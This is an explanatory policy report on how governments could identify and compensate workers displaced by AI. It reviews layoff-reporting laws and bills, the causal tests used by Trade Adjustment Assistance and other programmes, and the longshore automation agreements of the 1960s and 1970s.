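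Some dispute that AI caused the slowdown. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, testified that the data on young workers were "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs". According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), she added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out, which would suggest other economic causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Comparing occupations within a firm controls for shocks that affect all its staff equally, but not for shocks that affect its programmers more than its cleaners.

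Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer-support staff, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. By 2024, using chatbots had made no measurable difference to either, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. This conflicts with the US decline less than it seems to, because that decline is among people seeking their first job and most of the Danish workers already had one.

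All of this evidence is getting old. The Danish records end before AI systems could do long tasks on their own, and employment of US claims adjusters fell 21 percent in the year to May 2026. In the period the studies cover, the losses researchers can detect are mostly hires that never happened. If a group that would have had 10,000 young workers is 13 percent smaller, about 1,300 people are studying, unemployed or working in other jobs instead, and payroll records don't distinguish them from others in the same situation.

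### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

An official could avoid statistical estimates by asking employers why they cut jobs. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that US employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to the Challenger, Gray & Christmas tally. The 2026 figure averages about 13,000 cuts a month, less than 1 percent of the more than 1.5 million people US employers normally lay off or discharge each month.

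The monthly figures also vary widely. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to a Chinese report on the tally, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). AI's effect on work can't have grown that much in a month. The tally records announcements, and a few big companies can dominate it. Procter & Gamble said in November that it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, as Blumenfeld reports. Some of the people who would have held those jobs in 2030 probably don't work for the company yet, and some who hold them now will have retired. An official could learn the company and the percentage from a plan like this, but couldn't identify the individual workers.

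Employers have reason to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. But when Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, more than 80 percent of the firms reported that AI had not changed their employment over the previous three years. On average, the firms expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

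### New York's checkbox

Companies answer differently on New York's official layoff notices. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and New York has a stricter version. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file a notice whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and those who tick the box must name the technology. In about a year, more than 160 companies filed notices, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, National Law Review reports. The filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026).

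Nationally, employers cited AI for about 5 percent of the job cuts they announced from January to November 2025. At that rate, seven or eight of the 160 companies in New York would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough because the national figure counts jobs rather than companies, and a few large employers account for many of those jobs. But the box covers any cuts that automation contributed to, so it is hard to explain why none of the companies ticked it unless some were reluctant to.

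One reason employers might hide AI's role in layoffs is to protect their reputations. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells software for handling layoffs, as warning of "real reputational risk" in blaming AI explicitly. The form also gives employers a lot of discretion. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

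A payment scheme would make the answers less reliable. If an employer owed money each time it ticked the box, it would have a strong reason to leave it blank. If a public fund paid, the employer could tick the box at no cost and let its former staff collect the money. Employers' answers have had no consequences so far, yet they already conflict with what companies tell the press.

Employers don't have to file a notice for many layoffs. The federal act covers employers with at least 100 workers and layoffs of at least 50 people at one location, and New York's covers employers with at least 50 workers and some layoffs of as few as 25, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). The claims firm earns $2 million a year in fees, so it almost certainly has fewer than 50 employees and could dismiss all ten handlers without filing a notice.

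The notices that New York publishes don't name workers either. In November 2026 the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges gave notice that it was closing a Manhattan site with 731 workers. Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026) reproduces the public entry, which lists the employer, the address, the number of workers and the reason, given as "Other". Employers do have the names, since WARN laws require them to notify the affected workers or their union as well as the state.

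### New reporting laws in the states

Two more states have added AI to their layoff notices. Connecticut's rule took effect in October 2026 and covers job cuts connected to AI or other technological changes, according to Giella. California's governor signed a similar law on 30 September. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that the law requires extra disclosures when AI or another automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination, but doesn't change the size thresholds or penalties. The law takes effect in July 2027, after which a state agency will publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement.

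New York's legislature went further in June 2026, passing a bill under which businesses with more than 50 employees may have to report every year on AI's effect on hiring, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill, the AI Labor Information Act, also covers publicly traded companies. Each employer would report how many employees it had displaced because of AI, how many hours it had cut, how many posts it had chosen not to refill, and how many jobs AI had created. On 27 August, the sponsors were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

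That bill would cover a handler whose hours the firm cut in half, as well as jobs that disappear through turnover. But employers would report numbers, which the state would combine by industry, region and business size before publishing them. An economist could use the results to see where displacement is happening, but a displaced handler could not use them to prove that her employer had counted her.

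### What the two bills in Congress would record

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would apply to publicly traded companies, federal agencies and whichever large private companies the Labor Department chose to add. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, they would have to report four numbers:

1. people laid off because AI had replaced or automated their functions;
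2. people hired because of AI;
3. posts left unfilled because AI had taken over their functions;
4. people in retraining because of AI.

In each case the change would have to be "substantially due" to AI. The department would publish the data on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' website.

The bill counts an unfilled post only if somebody held it during the previous quarter. If a firm buys an AI system instead of adding ten people to its claims team, it has nothing to report, although it has removed as many openings as a firm that lets ten posts lapse. Employers would also give industry codes for each number, but the bill doesn't require occupations, so a report that 400 people lost their jobs in insurance would not show whether they were claims handlers, programmers or receptionists. The bill sets no penalty for failing to report or for reporting wrongly.

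Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the bill on 5 November 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. A bipartisan group introduced a version in the House in June 2026. Neither chamber had passed it by early December.

The other bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, focuses more on forecasting. It would set up a research hub in the Labor Department and require employment forecasts with uncertainty ranges. It would also amend the federal notice rules to require employers to state when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and estimate the percentage of job losses it caused, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*. If an employer dismissed 200 people and put the figure at 40 percent, the notice would attribute 80 of the lost jobs to AI without identifying the workers who had held them.

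The bill would direct officials to study a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program", whose name resembles that of the long-running US programme for workers who lost jobs to imports. Senator Jim Banks introduced the bill in December 2025, and a Senate subcommittee held the July hearing on it. Like the Clarity Act, it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

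These laws and bills also set different thresholds for AI's role. On New York's form, employers report whether automation contributed to a layoff. California's law applies when AI caused the layoff, and the two federal bills use the test of whether AI was a substantial reason for it. Suppose a firm dismisses 100 people mainly because it lost a client, but would have kept 20 of them if it had not bought an AI system. It should tick New York's box, could reasonably argue that California's law doesn't apply, and could answer yes or no to the federal questions. Roll Call reports that Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked the senators in July to set standard definitions so that researchers could "compare apples to apples".

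### From totals to names

Governments already hold records that name nearly every employee. For unemployment insurance, US employers report each worker's name and quarterly pay to the state. Most states don't collect workers' occupations. Palagashvili urged senators to add occupations to these records so that researchers could see which jobs were growing or shrinking. A state with that information could also list every claims handler whose pay from a firm stopped soon after the firm reported AI layoffs.

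The PREPARE Act would build something similar for research by having the Census Bureau track how workers move between occupations, starting with at least 15 that AI is likely to affect. The Bureau can do this because it links individual records over time, but federal law allows it to use those records only for statistics. It could report, for example, that a third of former claims handlers had moved into lower-paid work, but not give their names to a payment office.

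Even a complete list of former claims handlers would not show why each of them had left. How sure an official could be depends on how she lost the work:

| Group | Who could name them | How sure an official could be that AI caused the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff dismissed when AI took over their whole team's work | The employer | Fairly sure, if the work continued and the firm had no other plan to cut the team |
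| Staff dismissed in a wider restructuring | The employer | Unsure about any one person, though the employer might estimate a percentage |
| Staff dismissed by a rival that lost business | The rival | Rarely sure, even about the group |
| Freelancers with fewer orders | Online marketplaces and tax offices | Fairly sure about some kinds of work, but not about one person |
| People whose occupation pays less than it would have | The state, if it recorded occupations | Able to estimate an average loss at best |
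| People whom firms would have hired | Nobody | Unable to assess individuals, although the evidence for the group is growing |

An official could check the case of the ten handlers in the first row using the firm's payroll, the AI supplier's contract, and the number of claims settled before and after the switch. If the firm dismissed all ten within weeks of installing the system and settled as many claims as before, AI is the obvious explanation. The official would still need to check whether the firm had been about to send the work abroad, using emails and contractors' quotes that predated the scheme.

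Such clear cases may become rarer if payments depend on them. A firm that had to pay for every handler it dismissed would have another reason to shrink by not replacing staff who leave, as Chubb expects to do. The people who lost out would then be applicants whom nobody could identify.

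## How did earlier programmes decide why someone lost a job?

An official choosing which former claims handlers to pay would need a causal test, which is a rule for deciding whether a job loss had the cause that the programme compensates. The United States has tried several. Its main programme for workers who lost jobs to imports investigated each group of dismissals. A rule for railway mergers puts most of the burden of proof on the employer, and a programme for Californian timber workers presumed the cause without requiring proof.

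### Trade Adjustment Assistance and its test

In 1954 David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, proposed federal help for workers who lost their jobs to imports. The presidential commission he sat on rejected the idea 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy took it up as a senator, and it helped him win union support for his presidential campaign. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 then combined lower tariffs with a new programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), as Leibenluft recounts in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

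Under the original test, workers had to show that trade agreements had increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. In more than six years they filed 26 applications, and the government approved none. The first approvals came in November 1969. Leibenluft blames wording that Congress had tightened during negotiations, an even stricter reading by the tariff commission, and neglect by the White House.

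Congress loosened the test in 1974. Under the U.S. Code's *Customs Duties* title, a group of workers can qualify if the Labor Department finds that:

1. a significant number or proportion of the firm's workers have lost jobs or hours, or are about to;
2. the firm's sales or production have fallen;
3. imports of competing goods have risen;
4. the rise in imports "contributed importantly" to both the job losses and the fall in sales or production.

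Under the law, an important cause need not be the most important one, so a group of workers could qualify because of imports even if machines also contributed to their job losses. Workers could also qualify if their employer moved production abroad. The law later allowed workers at an affected firm's suppliers or customers to qualify too.

Suppose a factory with 200 workers loses a fifth of its sales to imports, installs robots and dismisses 80 people. The lost sales might account for 40 of the dismissals and the robots for the other 40. The department could certify all 80, so the 40 displaced by robots would get the same help as the rest. But if the robots had kept sales from falling, all 80 would fail the import test, even if the owner had bought the robots to survive foreign competition.

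### From petition to payment

Eligibility began with a petition. Hyman (2018) calculates in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* that groups of three or more workers filed 38 percent of petitions and employers 36 percent, with unions and state career centres filing the rest. An investigator in Washington then examined the firm's sales, imports and any work it had moved abroad. Investigators could subpoena confidential records and typically decided within 60 days. Between 1974 and 2016 the petitions covered about 8.2 million workers, and the department approved about 63 percent of them.

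Each certification covered a plant for a period of roughly three years, from up to a year before the petition to two years after the decision. Everyone the plant dismissed in that period qualified, regardless of who had filed the petition. A machinist therefore didn't have to prove that imports had eliminated her job rather than a coworker's.

Certified workers could get funding for training and some relocation costs, as well as help finding a job, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). When their unemployment insurance ran out, those in training could keep receiving the same weekly amount, for a combined total of up to 130 weeks. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive wage insurance instead. None of these payments depended on how much anyone had earned from the imports.

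The cause of a job loss can be hard to establish in service work. On 6 June 2024 the U.S. Department of Labor received a petition from Georgia for an estimated 290 workers at Teleperformance USA. Teleperformance runs call centres in many countries for other companies, so it could have moved the calls abroad, automated them or lost a client. The list of petitions in the department's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) does not give the reason for the job losses.

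Under the rules that applied until June 2021, an investigator could have asked the company where it had answered the calls before and after the layoffs. If the calls had moved to an office abroad, the workers would probably have qualified. If software had taken over the calls, the workers would not have qualified, although they would have lost the same jobs. If both had happened, the investigator would have had to judge whether the move abroad was an important enough part of the change. Nobody made that judgment, because the programme had stopped accepting new groups two years before the petition arrived.

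### How much depended on the investigator

Approval rates under TAA moved too sharply for changes in trade to explain them. Leibenluft reports that the department approved 65 percent of claims in the late 1970s and 81 percent in 1980, then fewer than 15 percent in 1981 and 1982, when the Reagan administration took a harder line. The recession may have brought weaker claims, but it is implausible that the share of claimed losses caused by imports fell that far in one year.

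Hyman found a subtler inconsistency between investigators working under the same rules. Supervisors assigned petitions mainly by how busy each investigator was, though they also considered experience with the company or industry. Hyman compared workers in the same narrowly defined industry, adjusting for the investigators' experience and specialisation. When a petition went to an investigator whose approval rate on other petitions was ten percentage points higher, the workers' chance of approval rose by about six points.

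At that rate, a group whose petition went to an investigator who approved 70 percent of cases would be about 12 points more likely to qualify than a similar group whose investigator approved 50 percent. The choice of investigator wouldn't matter if the evidence always showed why the jobs were lost. Many petitions may have been clear-cut, and Hyman's comparison doesn't show which investigator was right about the others. But in borderline cases, two officials could apply the words "contributed importantly" and reach opposite answers, so a worker's training and income support depended partly on which investigator was available.

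Approval rates also varied with who filed the petition, and were 22 percentage points higher for employers than for state career centres. Employers may have filed mostly when they knew the case was strong, but they also had the sales records investigators needed.

An official investigating whether AI caused a job loss would probably have less evidence. Customs data show whether imports of a product have risen, but no equivalent public record shows which firms' software has taken over which tasks.

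### Whether the help worked, and whom it reached

Evaluations of TAA disagree about whether it raised workers' earnings. The research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates led the best-known study, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012). It followed people in 26 states who had lost jobs in about 2005 and 2006, and compared TAA participants with other unemployed manufacturing workers from the same areas, matched on earnings, age, time in the old job and many other characteristics.

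Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, against 6 weeks for the comparison group. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, they still earned about $3,300 less than that group, although they worked nearly as many weeks. Only 37 percent of those who trained for an occupation were working in it. Leibenluft cites a related estimate that the programme left society $53,802 worse off per participant, not counting any help it gave in passing free-trade laws.

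Hyman followed about 300,000 displaced workers through employment records from 24 states and the District of Columbia, and used differences in investigators' leniency to estimate the effect of TAA approval. Workers who received TAA gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not received it. By then, their annual earnings were no longer higher.

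Part of the disagreement is about timing. Many of the trainees Schochet and colleagues studied finished their courses during the 2008–09 recession, by which time much of the comparison group had found work, and the study ended after four years. The causal test also made a fair comparison difficult, because participants came from plants that had lost business to imports, while the comparison group had lost manufacturing jobs for other reasons and may have had better prospects of finding similar work. Schochet and colleagues acknowledged that matching might not remove such differences.

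Hyman's design handles this problem better because he compared similar petitions that different investigators had handled. But his estimate applies only to workers whose approval depended on which investigator they got, and his sample came mostly from stand-alone manufacturing plants. His estimate is therefore stronger evidence for helping borderline applicants than for predicting how the same training would affect an insurance clerk.

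Most people who lost work to imports never received TAA benefits. Leibenluft cites an estimate by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that competition from China eliminated as many as two million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. In the study by Schochet and colleagues, only about half of eligible workers received a significant service. The share was 30 percent or less in some states and above 80 percent in others.

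Certification usually took one or two months, but the department couldn't start until somebody filed a petition. About 27 percent of participants had claimed unemployment insurance more than 90 days before they became eligible for TAA. A few had gone back to their old jobs in between, but others had spent those months without the programme's help.

The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election, job losses to foreign competition reduced the governing party's vote more than other job losses did. According to Leibenluft's account, the effect was larger where more workers had been refused TAA.

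### What has happened since the programme lapsed

Congress last renewed TAA in 2015 and set an end date for it. The rules narrowed automatically in July 2021, so new groups of service workers could no longer qualify, and neither could most people whose jobs had moved to a country without a US free-trade agreement, such as China. Since 1 July 2022 the department has been unable to investigate petitions or certify new groups.

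The end date also excluded people whose employers the department had already investigated. At Electrolux in Tennessee, about 1,925 workers were in a certified group but still had their jobs on 1 July 2022. When they later lost those jobs, they could get nothing, even though the department had accepted that trade was the cause.

Petitions have kept arriving, and by 3 March 2025 the U.S. Department of Labor had 1,147 that it could not investigate, covering 192,296 workers. The employers named in them include Google, Intuit and Wells Fargo. The department closed its online filing system in May 2025 but still takes petitions by fax and email, according to a department notice. Congress still funds benefits for people who were already receiving them, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports.

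Two sets of legislators have tried to restart the programme, so far without success. *Fetterman, Colleagues Push to Revive Successful Program and Defend American Workers* (2025), from Sen. John Fetterman's office, describes a Senate bill that would restore it through 2031. The *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) followed in the U.S. House of Representatives that March.

### Proposals to cover technology

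In May 2018, four Democratic senators introduced a bill to extend TAA to workers who lost jobs to automation. It died in committee, according to LegiScan's *TAA for Automation Act of 2018* (2018). Senator Gary Peters and three colleagues tried again in December 2019 with the U.S. Senate's *TAA for Automation Act of 2019* (2019), which would have added automation to the list of qualifying causes of job loss. The sponsors argued that workers displaced by technology could not get the help that TAA gave others, according to *Cortez Masto Introduces Bill to Help Workers Who Lose Their Jobs* (2019), from Senator Catherine Cortez Masto's office.

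That bill would have made some investigations easier because it listed both trade and automation, so an official could have approved the 80 factory workers without asking whether imports or robots mattered more. But the department would still have had to separate automation from lost clients, bad management and recessions. According to LegiScan's *TAA for Automation Act of 2019* (2019), the bill would also have required the department to state the basis for each certification. The department therefore couldn't have avoided choosing a cause altogether. This version also died in committee.

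Recent bills are more cautious. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would allow $1 million and two years to study a Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program. Under the U.S. Senate text, the study would cover how much evidence a worker should need, whether petitions should come from individuals or groups, whether officials could give preliminary approval before they finish investigating, and whether the department could use AI to help judge petitions. Unlike TAA, the proposed programme might cover job-seekers affected by AI as well as people who have lost jobs.

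In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte included a study of the same programme in a draft of a wider bill, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, would create a national board to support training in response to AI. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and work between March 2025 and March 2026, and questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Two older programmes dealt with the same uncertainty by changing who had to prove the cause.

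### Making the railway prove another cause

When US railways merge, regulators require them to protect employees who lose jobs or pay as a result. The Interstate Commerce Commission wrote the standard terms, called the New York Dock conditions after a 1979 decision on the New York Dock Railway's takeover of a Brooklyn terminal line. The commission's successor, the Surface Transportation Board, still imposes them.

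A railway worker who claims protection must identify the transaction that affected her and the facts she relies on. The railway must then prove that something else caused her loss. For example, a clerk who loses her job eight months after a merger might point out that the new owner moved her office's work to another city. To defeat her claim, the railway would need evidence that something else, such as a fall in freight traffic, would have eliminated the job anyway.

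The protection entitles a dismissed worker to her average monthly pay over her last 12 months of work, less unemployment benefits and what she earns elsewhere. The payments last for up to six years, but no longer than she had worked for the railway. If she had earned $5,000 a month and found a job at $3,000, the railway would owe her $2,000 a month. A worker who keeps her job at lower pay can claim the difference.

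The railway pays the claims, so it has good reason to contest them. Either side can take a dispute to arbitration if they can't settle it within 20 days. Many disputes are about whether a merger or a general loss of business eliminated a job, much like the disputes over imports under TAA. The difference is that a worker who has identified a transaction that could plausibly have affected her should win if the arbitrator remains unsure.

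This rule suits mergers because each one has a date, a public file and a decision approving it, which automation rarely has. A railway that introduces new software without a merger owes nothing under the New York Dock conditions, no matter how many clerks it dismisses.

### Presuming the cause in the redwoods

In March 1978 Congress added 48,000 acres to Redwood National Park in northern California, which put a large area of timber off limits to loggers and sawmills. The same law created the Redwood Employee Protection Program, which offered income support, severance pay, retraining and help with moving to workers who had worked long enough for timber employers that depended on the affected land.

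The law conclusively presumed that the park's expansion had caused any layoff of a covered worker between 31 May 1977 and 30 September 1980. Workers therefore did not have to prove why they had lost their jobs, and an official could not refuse a claim by showing that the mill had closed for some other reason. The main exception was for workers whose own conduct would have disqualified them from unemployment insurance.

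The period the programme covered made over-payment almost certain. It began ten months before the law passed, presumably to include companies that had cut jobs in anticipation, and it overlapped with a slump in house-building. US housing starts fell by about a third between 1978 and 1980, and sawmills across the country laid people off. Some of the mills near the park would have cut jobs even if Congress had not changed the park's boundary, and taxpayers supported their workers on the same terms as the rest.

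Even with a presumption, someone has to settle disputes over which employers depended on the land, who had worked long enough and whether a departure was a layoff. Payroll and timber records are enough to settle most of these, but no record shows how many people a mill would have employed if the park had stayed the same size.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

| Programme | What the worker's side must show | Who pays | Likeliest mistake |
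|---|---|---|---|
| TAA | Facts that persuade an investigator that trade was an important cause | Federal government | Refusing or never reaching people who lost work to trade |
| New York Dock conditions | A merger or similar transaction, and how it affected the worker | The railway | Paying when the railway can't document another cause |
| Redwood programme | A layoff from a covered employer between two dates | Federal government | Paying people who would have lost their jobs anyway |

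A programme can avoid wrongly rejecting displaced workers by presuming that AI caused every layoff, but the cost of doing so depends on how many of the layoffs AI did cause. Suppose an industry dismisses 100 people, 60 of them because of AI, and each award is worth $20,000. If investigators approve 80 percent of the people whom AI displaced and mistakenly approve 20 percent of the others, the programme pays 48 displaced workers and 8 others a total of $1.12 million. Under the presumption, it pays all 100 people a total of $2 million. It reaches 12 more displaced workers for an extra $880,000, or about $73,000 each.

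If AI had caused 90 of the 100 dismissals, the presumption would cover 18 more displaced workers than the investigators would, at a cost of about $29,000 for each additional worker. It would also save the cost of the investigations and pay people sooner. Congress could defend the Redwood presumption because the park affected a small area and a few kinds of employer. But AI affects many industries at once, and often only some of the jobs in each, so a presumption broad enough to cover everyone displaced by AI would also cover many other people.

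Leibenluft nevertheless favours presumptions for AI. He argues that TAA's administrators put more effort into excluding ineligible workers than into enrolling eligible ones. He suggests making workers in certain high-risk occupations or industries automatically eligible when they lose their jobs. Claims adjusters would be obvious candidates, given how fast their employment has fallen. The ten handlers would then qualify as soon as the firm dismissed them, but so would a handler whose firm closed because its owner retired.

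Under the railway rule, the ten handlers would instead identify the AI licence and show that the firm still settled as many claims after they left. The firm would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway, perhaps by citing the $350,000 quote from the contractor abroad. This puts the burden of proof on the side that knows most about what would have happened, but it also makes the employer the workers' opponent. Under TAA, by contrast, more than a third of petitions came from employers, who could help their former staff without paying for it.

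## Has machine output been metered and paid to displaced workers before?

Several American unions have won payments tied to a machine's output or to the savings it made. East Coast dockworkers receive money from a charge on each ton of containerised cargo. Musicians won a royalty on records, miners a royalty on coal, and steelworkers at one company a share of measured cost savings. Tons and records were easy to count, but most of the money went to people who still worked in the industry, and nobody calculated how much of the output to credit to any displaced worker.

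### The 1960 agreement on the Pacific docks

In the 1950s the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) strongly influenced how cargo moved through Pacific ports. Its rules limited many sling loads to 2,100 pounds and required eight men in the hold at each hatch. Longshoremen sometimes had to unstack a loaded pallet on the dock and stack it again before it went aboard. These practices gave Pacific ports the highest dock costs in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971).

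The union's leaders could see coastal cargo moving to trucks and railways, and in 1957 they informally decided to let employers buy out the "property rights" that the rules gave to registered longshoremen (Keesling, *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, 1979). In its *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the Pacific Maritime Association, the employers' group, agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already accumulated under the 1959 contract, for a total of $29 million. In return, employers could bring in machines, change methods and cut the minimum crew in the hold to four.

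The annual payment was fixed, regardless of how much cargo the machines moved or how much money they saved. Employers could reduce it only if the union broke the agreement. The reduction could be up to $13,650, about a full day's contribution, for each day of an illegal stoppage.

About $2 million a year went towards a pay guarantee that depended on why a man had lost hours. If new methods reduced his work below 35 hours a week, averaged over a year, the fund would make up the difference. If his hours fell because trade had declined, it would pay nothing. A longshoreman who averaged 28 hours could receive seven hours' pay a week or none, depending on the reason. The agreement left the details to later negotiation and had no formula for a year with both new machines and a recession.

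Nobody ever had to apply the test. Average hours stayed above 35 throughout the agreement, partly because the Vietnam War increased military shipments.

The other $3 million a year went mainly towards retirement and death benefits. A longshoreman who retired at 65 with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 on top of his pension, whether or not he had ever lost work to a machine. So the fund reduced the workforce largely by paying older men to leave.

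### Who was on the list

The agreement covered "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, "minus attrition", so the number covered could only fall. The union called these longshoremen A men. Below them were the B men, who worked on the docks regularly but chose from the jobs the A men had left, and then casual workers, who were hired by the day. Neither the B men nor the casual workers had any claim on the fund.

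Stan Weir, a former B man, attacked the arrangement in *B Men and Automation* (Weir, 1967). He wrote that the older men who would receive the bonuses handled little more than half the tonnage that funded those bonuses. B men, casuals and younger men who became A men after 1960 handled the rest. The B men did most of the work deep in the holds, where he thought the speed-up was worst. They paid union dues but had no vote, and at meetings of the San Francisco local they had to sit in a separate part of the balcony.

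Weir opposed the union's president, Harry Bridges, and gave no figures for his estimate of who moved the cargo. But the text of the agreement does exclude B men and later recruits from the fund. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that some younger longshoremen called the agreement an "old man's contract". People who would have become longshoremen if the ports had kept their old methods were in the same position as the applicants the claims firm never hired.

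### Trying to measure the savings

From 1960 to 1963 the employers' Pacific Maritime Association kept elaborate productivity records to find out what the new methods were worth, but abandoned them as statistically unacceptable. According to Keesling, the association couldn't quantify all the variables that affect how fast a gang loads a ship. The mix of cargo was changing at the same time as the machines and the work rules, and a ton of loose sacks takes far longer to load than a ton of steel.

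The two sides also disagreed about what the figures meant. Employers thought the union was ignoring the contribution of their new equipment, while the union suspected them of hiding part of the gain. By the 1966 contract negotiations, one published estimate put the employers' net gain at $120 million.

Keesling later estimated that employers had saved almost $4.1 billion in labour costs between 1960 and 1977. For each year, he asked how many hours the cargo would have taken at the 1960 pace:

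Saving = (tons handled ÷ tons per hour in 1960 − hours actually worked) × labour cost per hour

In 1977 longshoremen handled 56.5 million tons of cargo in 12 million hours. At the 1960 pace of 0.837 tons an hour, the work would have taken about 67.5 million hours. The difference is 55.5 million hours, which at $15.53 an hour comes to about $860 million. The same calculation gives less than $1 million for 1961.

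Keesling's method gives savings of about $130 million up to mid-1966, so the $29 million fund that the longshoremen received for giving up their rules was roughly 22 percent of the savings. By mid-1971, employers had committed $63.5 million under two agreements, or 8 percent of savings of about $800 million. The $29 million fund is less than 1 percent of the full $4.1 billion in savings, but more than half of that total came after 1973, long after the first agreement had expired.

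No one could have shared out even those savings. At the 1960 pace, the cargo of 1977 would have needed about 34,000 full-time longshoremen, more than twice the number registered in 1960. Many shippers would have used other routes rather than pay for them. Keesling's figure also leaves out what companies spent on cranes, terminals and new ships, and it includes savings from shipping containers, which the 1960 agreement doesn't mention.

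### From a guarantee to a lump sum to a tax

The union and the employers had set money aside to compensate men for lost hours, but the guarantee paid out so little that $12.9 million, including interest, was left in 1966. They divided it equally among the men who had been fully registered in June 1960 and were still working in June 1966. Each received $1,223, though none had lost hours.

The 1966 contract dropped the guarantee at the union's request. Employers agreed to pay another $34.5 million over five years, much of it for a larger retirement bonus of $13,000. A qualified man who had retired just before the contract began would have received $7,920. According to Weir, 42 percent of the A men who voted opposed the new contract.

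Containers then spread faster than the union had expected. Warehouse workers, many of them members of the Teamsters union, could now pack a container miles from the port, and a crane could lift the whole container aboard. Longshoremen on the Pacific coast worked 23.5 million hours in 1960 and 19.6 million in 1970. In July 1971 they began a strike that closed the ports for a total of 134 days.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975* describes a metered payment in the February 1972 settlement. Employers would pay $1 for each long ton (2,240 pounds) of container cargo that anyone other than ILWU members packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. The tax would help fund a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for A men and 18 hours for B men, who were now included. Each taxed ton represented work that longshoremen might once have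 done, so nobody had to calculate how many hours they had lost.

Freight forwarders, the companies that arranged the packing, complained to the National Labor Relations Board that the tax was an illegal attempt to stop shipping lines from using them. The union and the employers put the settlement into effect on 15 May 1972, and a federal judge ruled the tax illegal the next day. The guarantee continued without the tax, and from 1973 employers again promised a fixed sum, up to $6 million a year. If a week's claims exceeded one fifty-second of that, each man received less.

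### Container royalties on the East Coast

On the Atlantic coast, a similar charge has lasted for more than 60 years. In late 1958, members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) in New York refused to handle containers that workers elsewhere had packed. Employers agreed in principle to compensate regular longshoremen for lost job opportunities. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972) records that in the autumn of 1959 the union proposed a royalty on containers, while employers offered 25 cents a ton on containerised cargo. Neither side accepted the other's proposal, and their December 1959 contract did not settle the question.

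The current *Master Contract* between the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and the United States Maritime Alliance, which represents employers, requires companies to pay three royalties, dating from 1960, 1971 and 1977. Each is $1 per ton of containerised cargo that ILA members have not packed or unpacked. The 1960 and 1977 royalties go to eligible dockworkers as extra pay, and the 1971 royalty funds their health care.

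If factory workers in Ohio pack ten tons of machine parts into a container for export, the shipping line owes $30, of which $20 goes towards dockworkers' pay and $10 towards their health care. If ILA members pack the same container at the pier, the shipping line owes nothing. The charge applies even if no dockworker would have packed those parts, so it measures the cargo that bypasses dockworkers rather than the jobs they lost.

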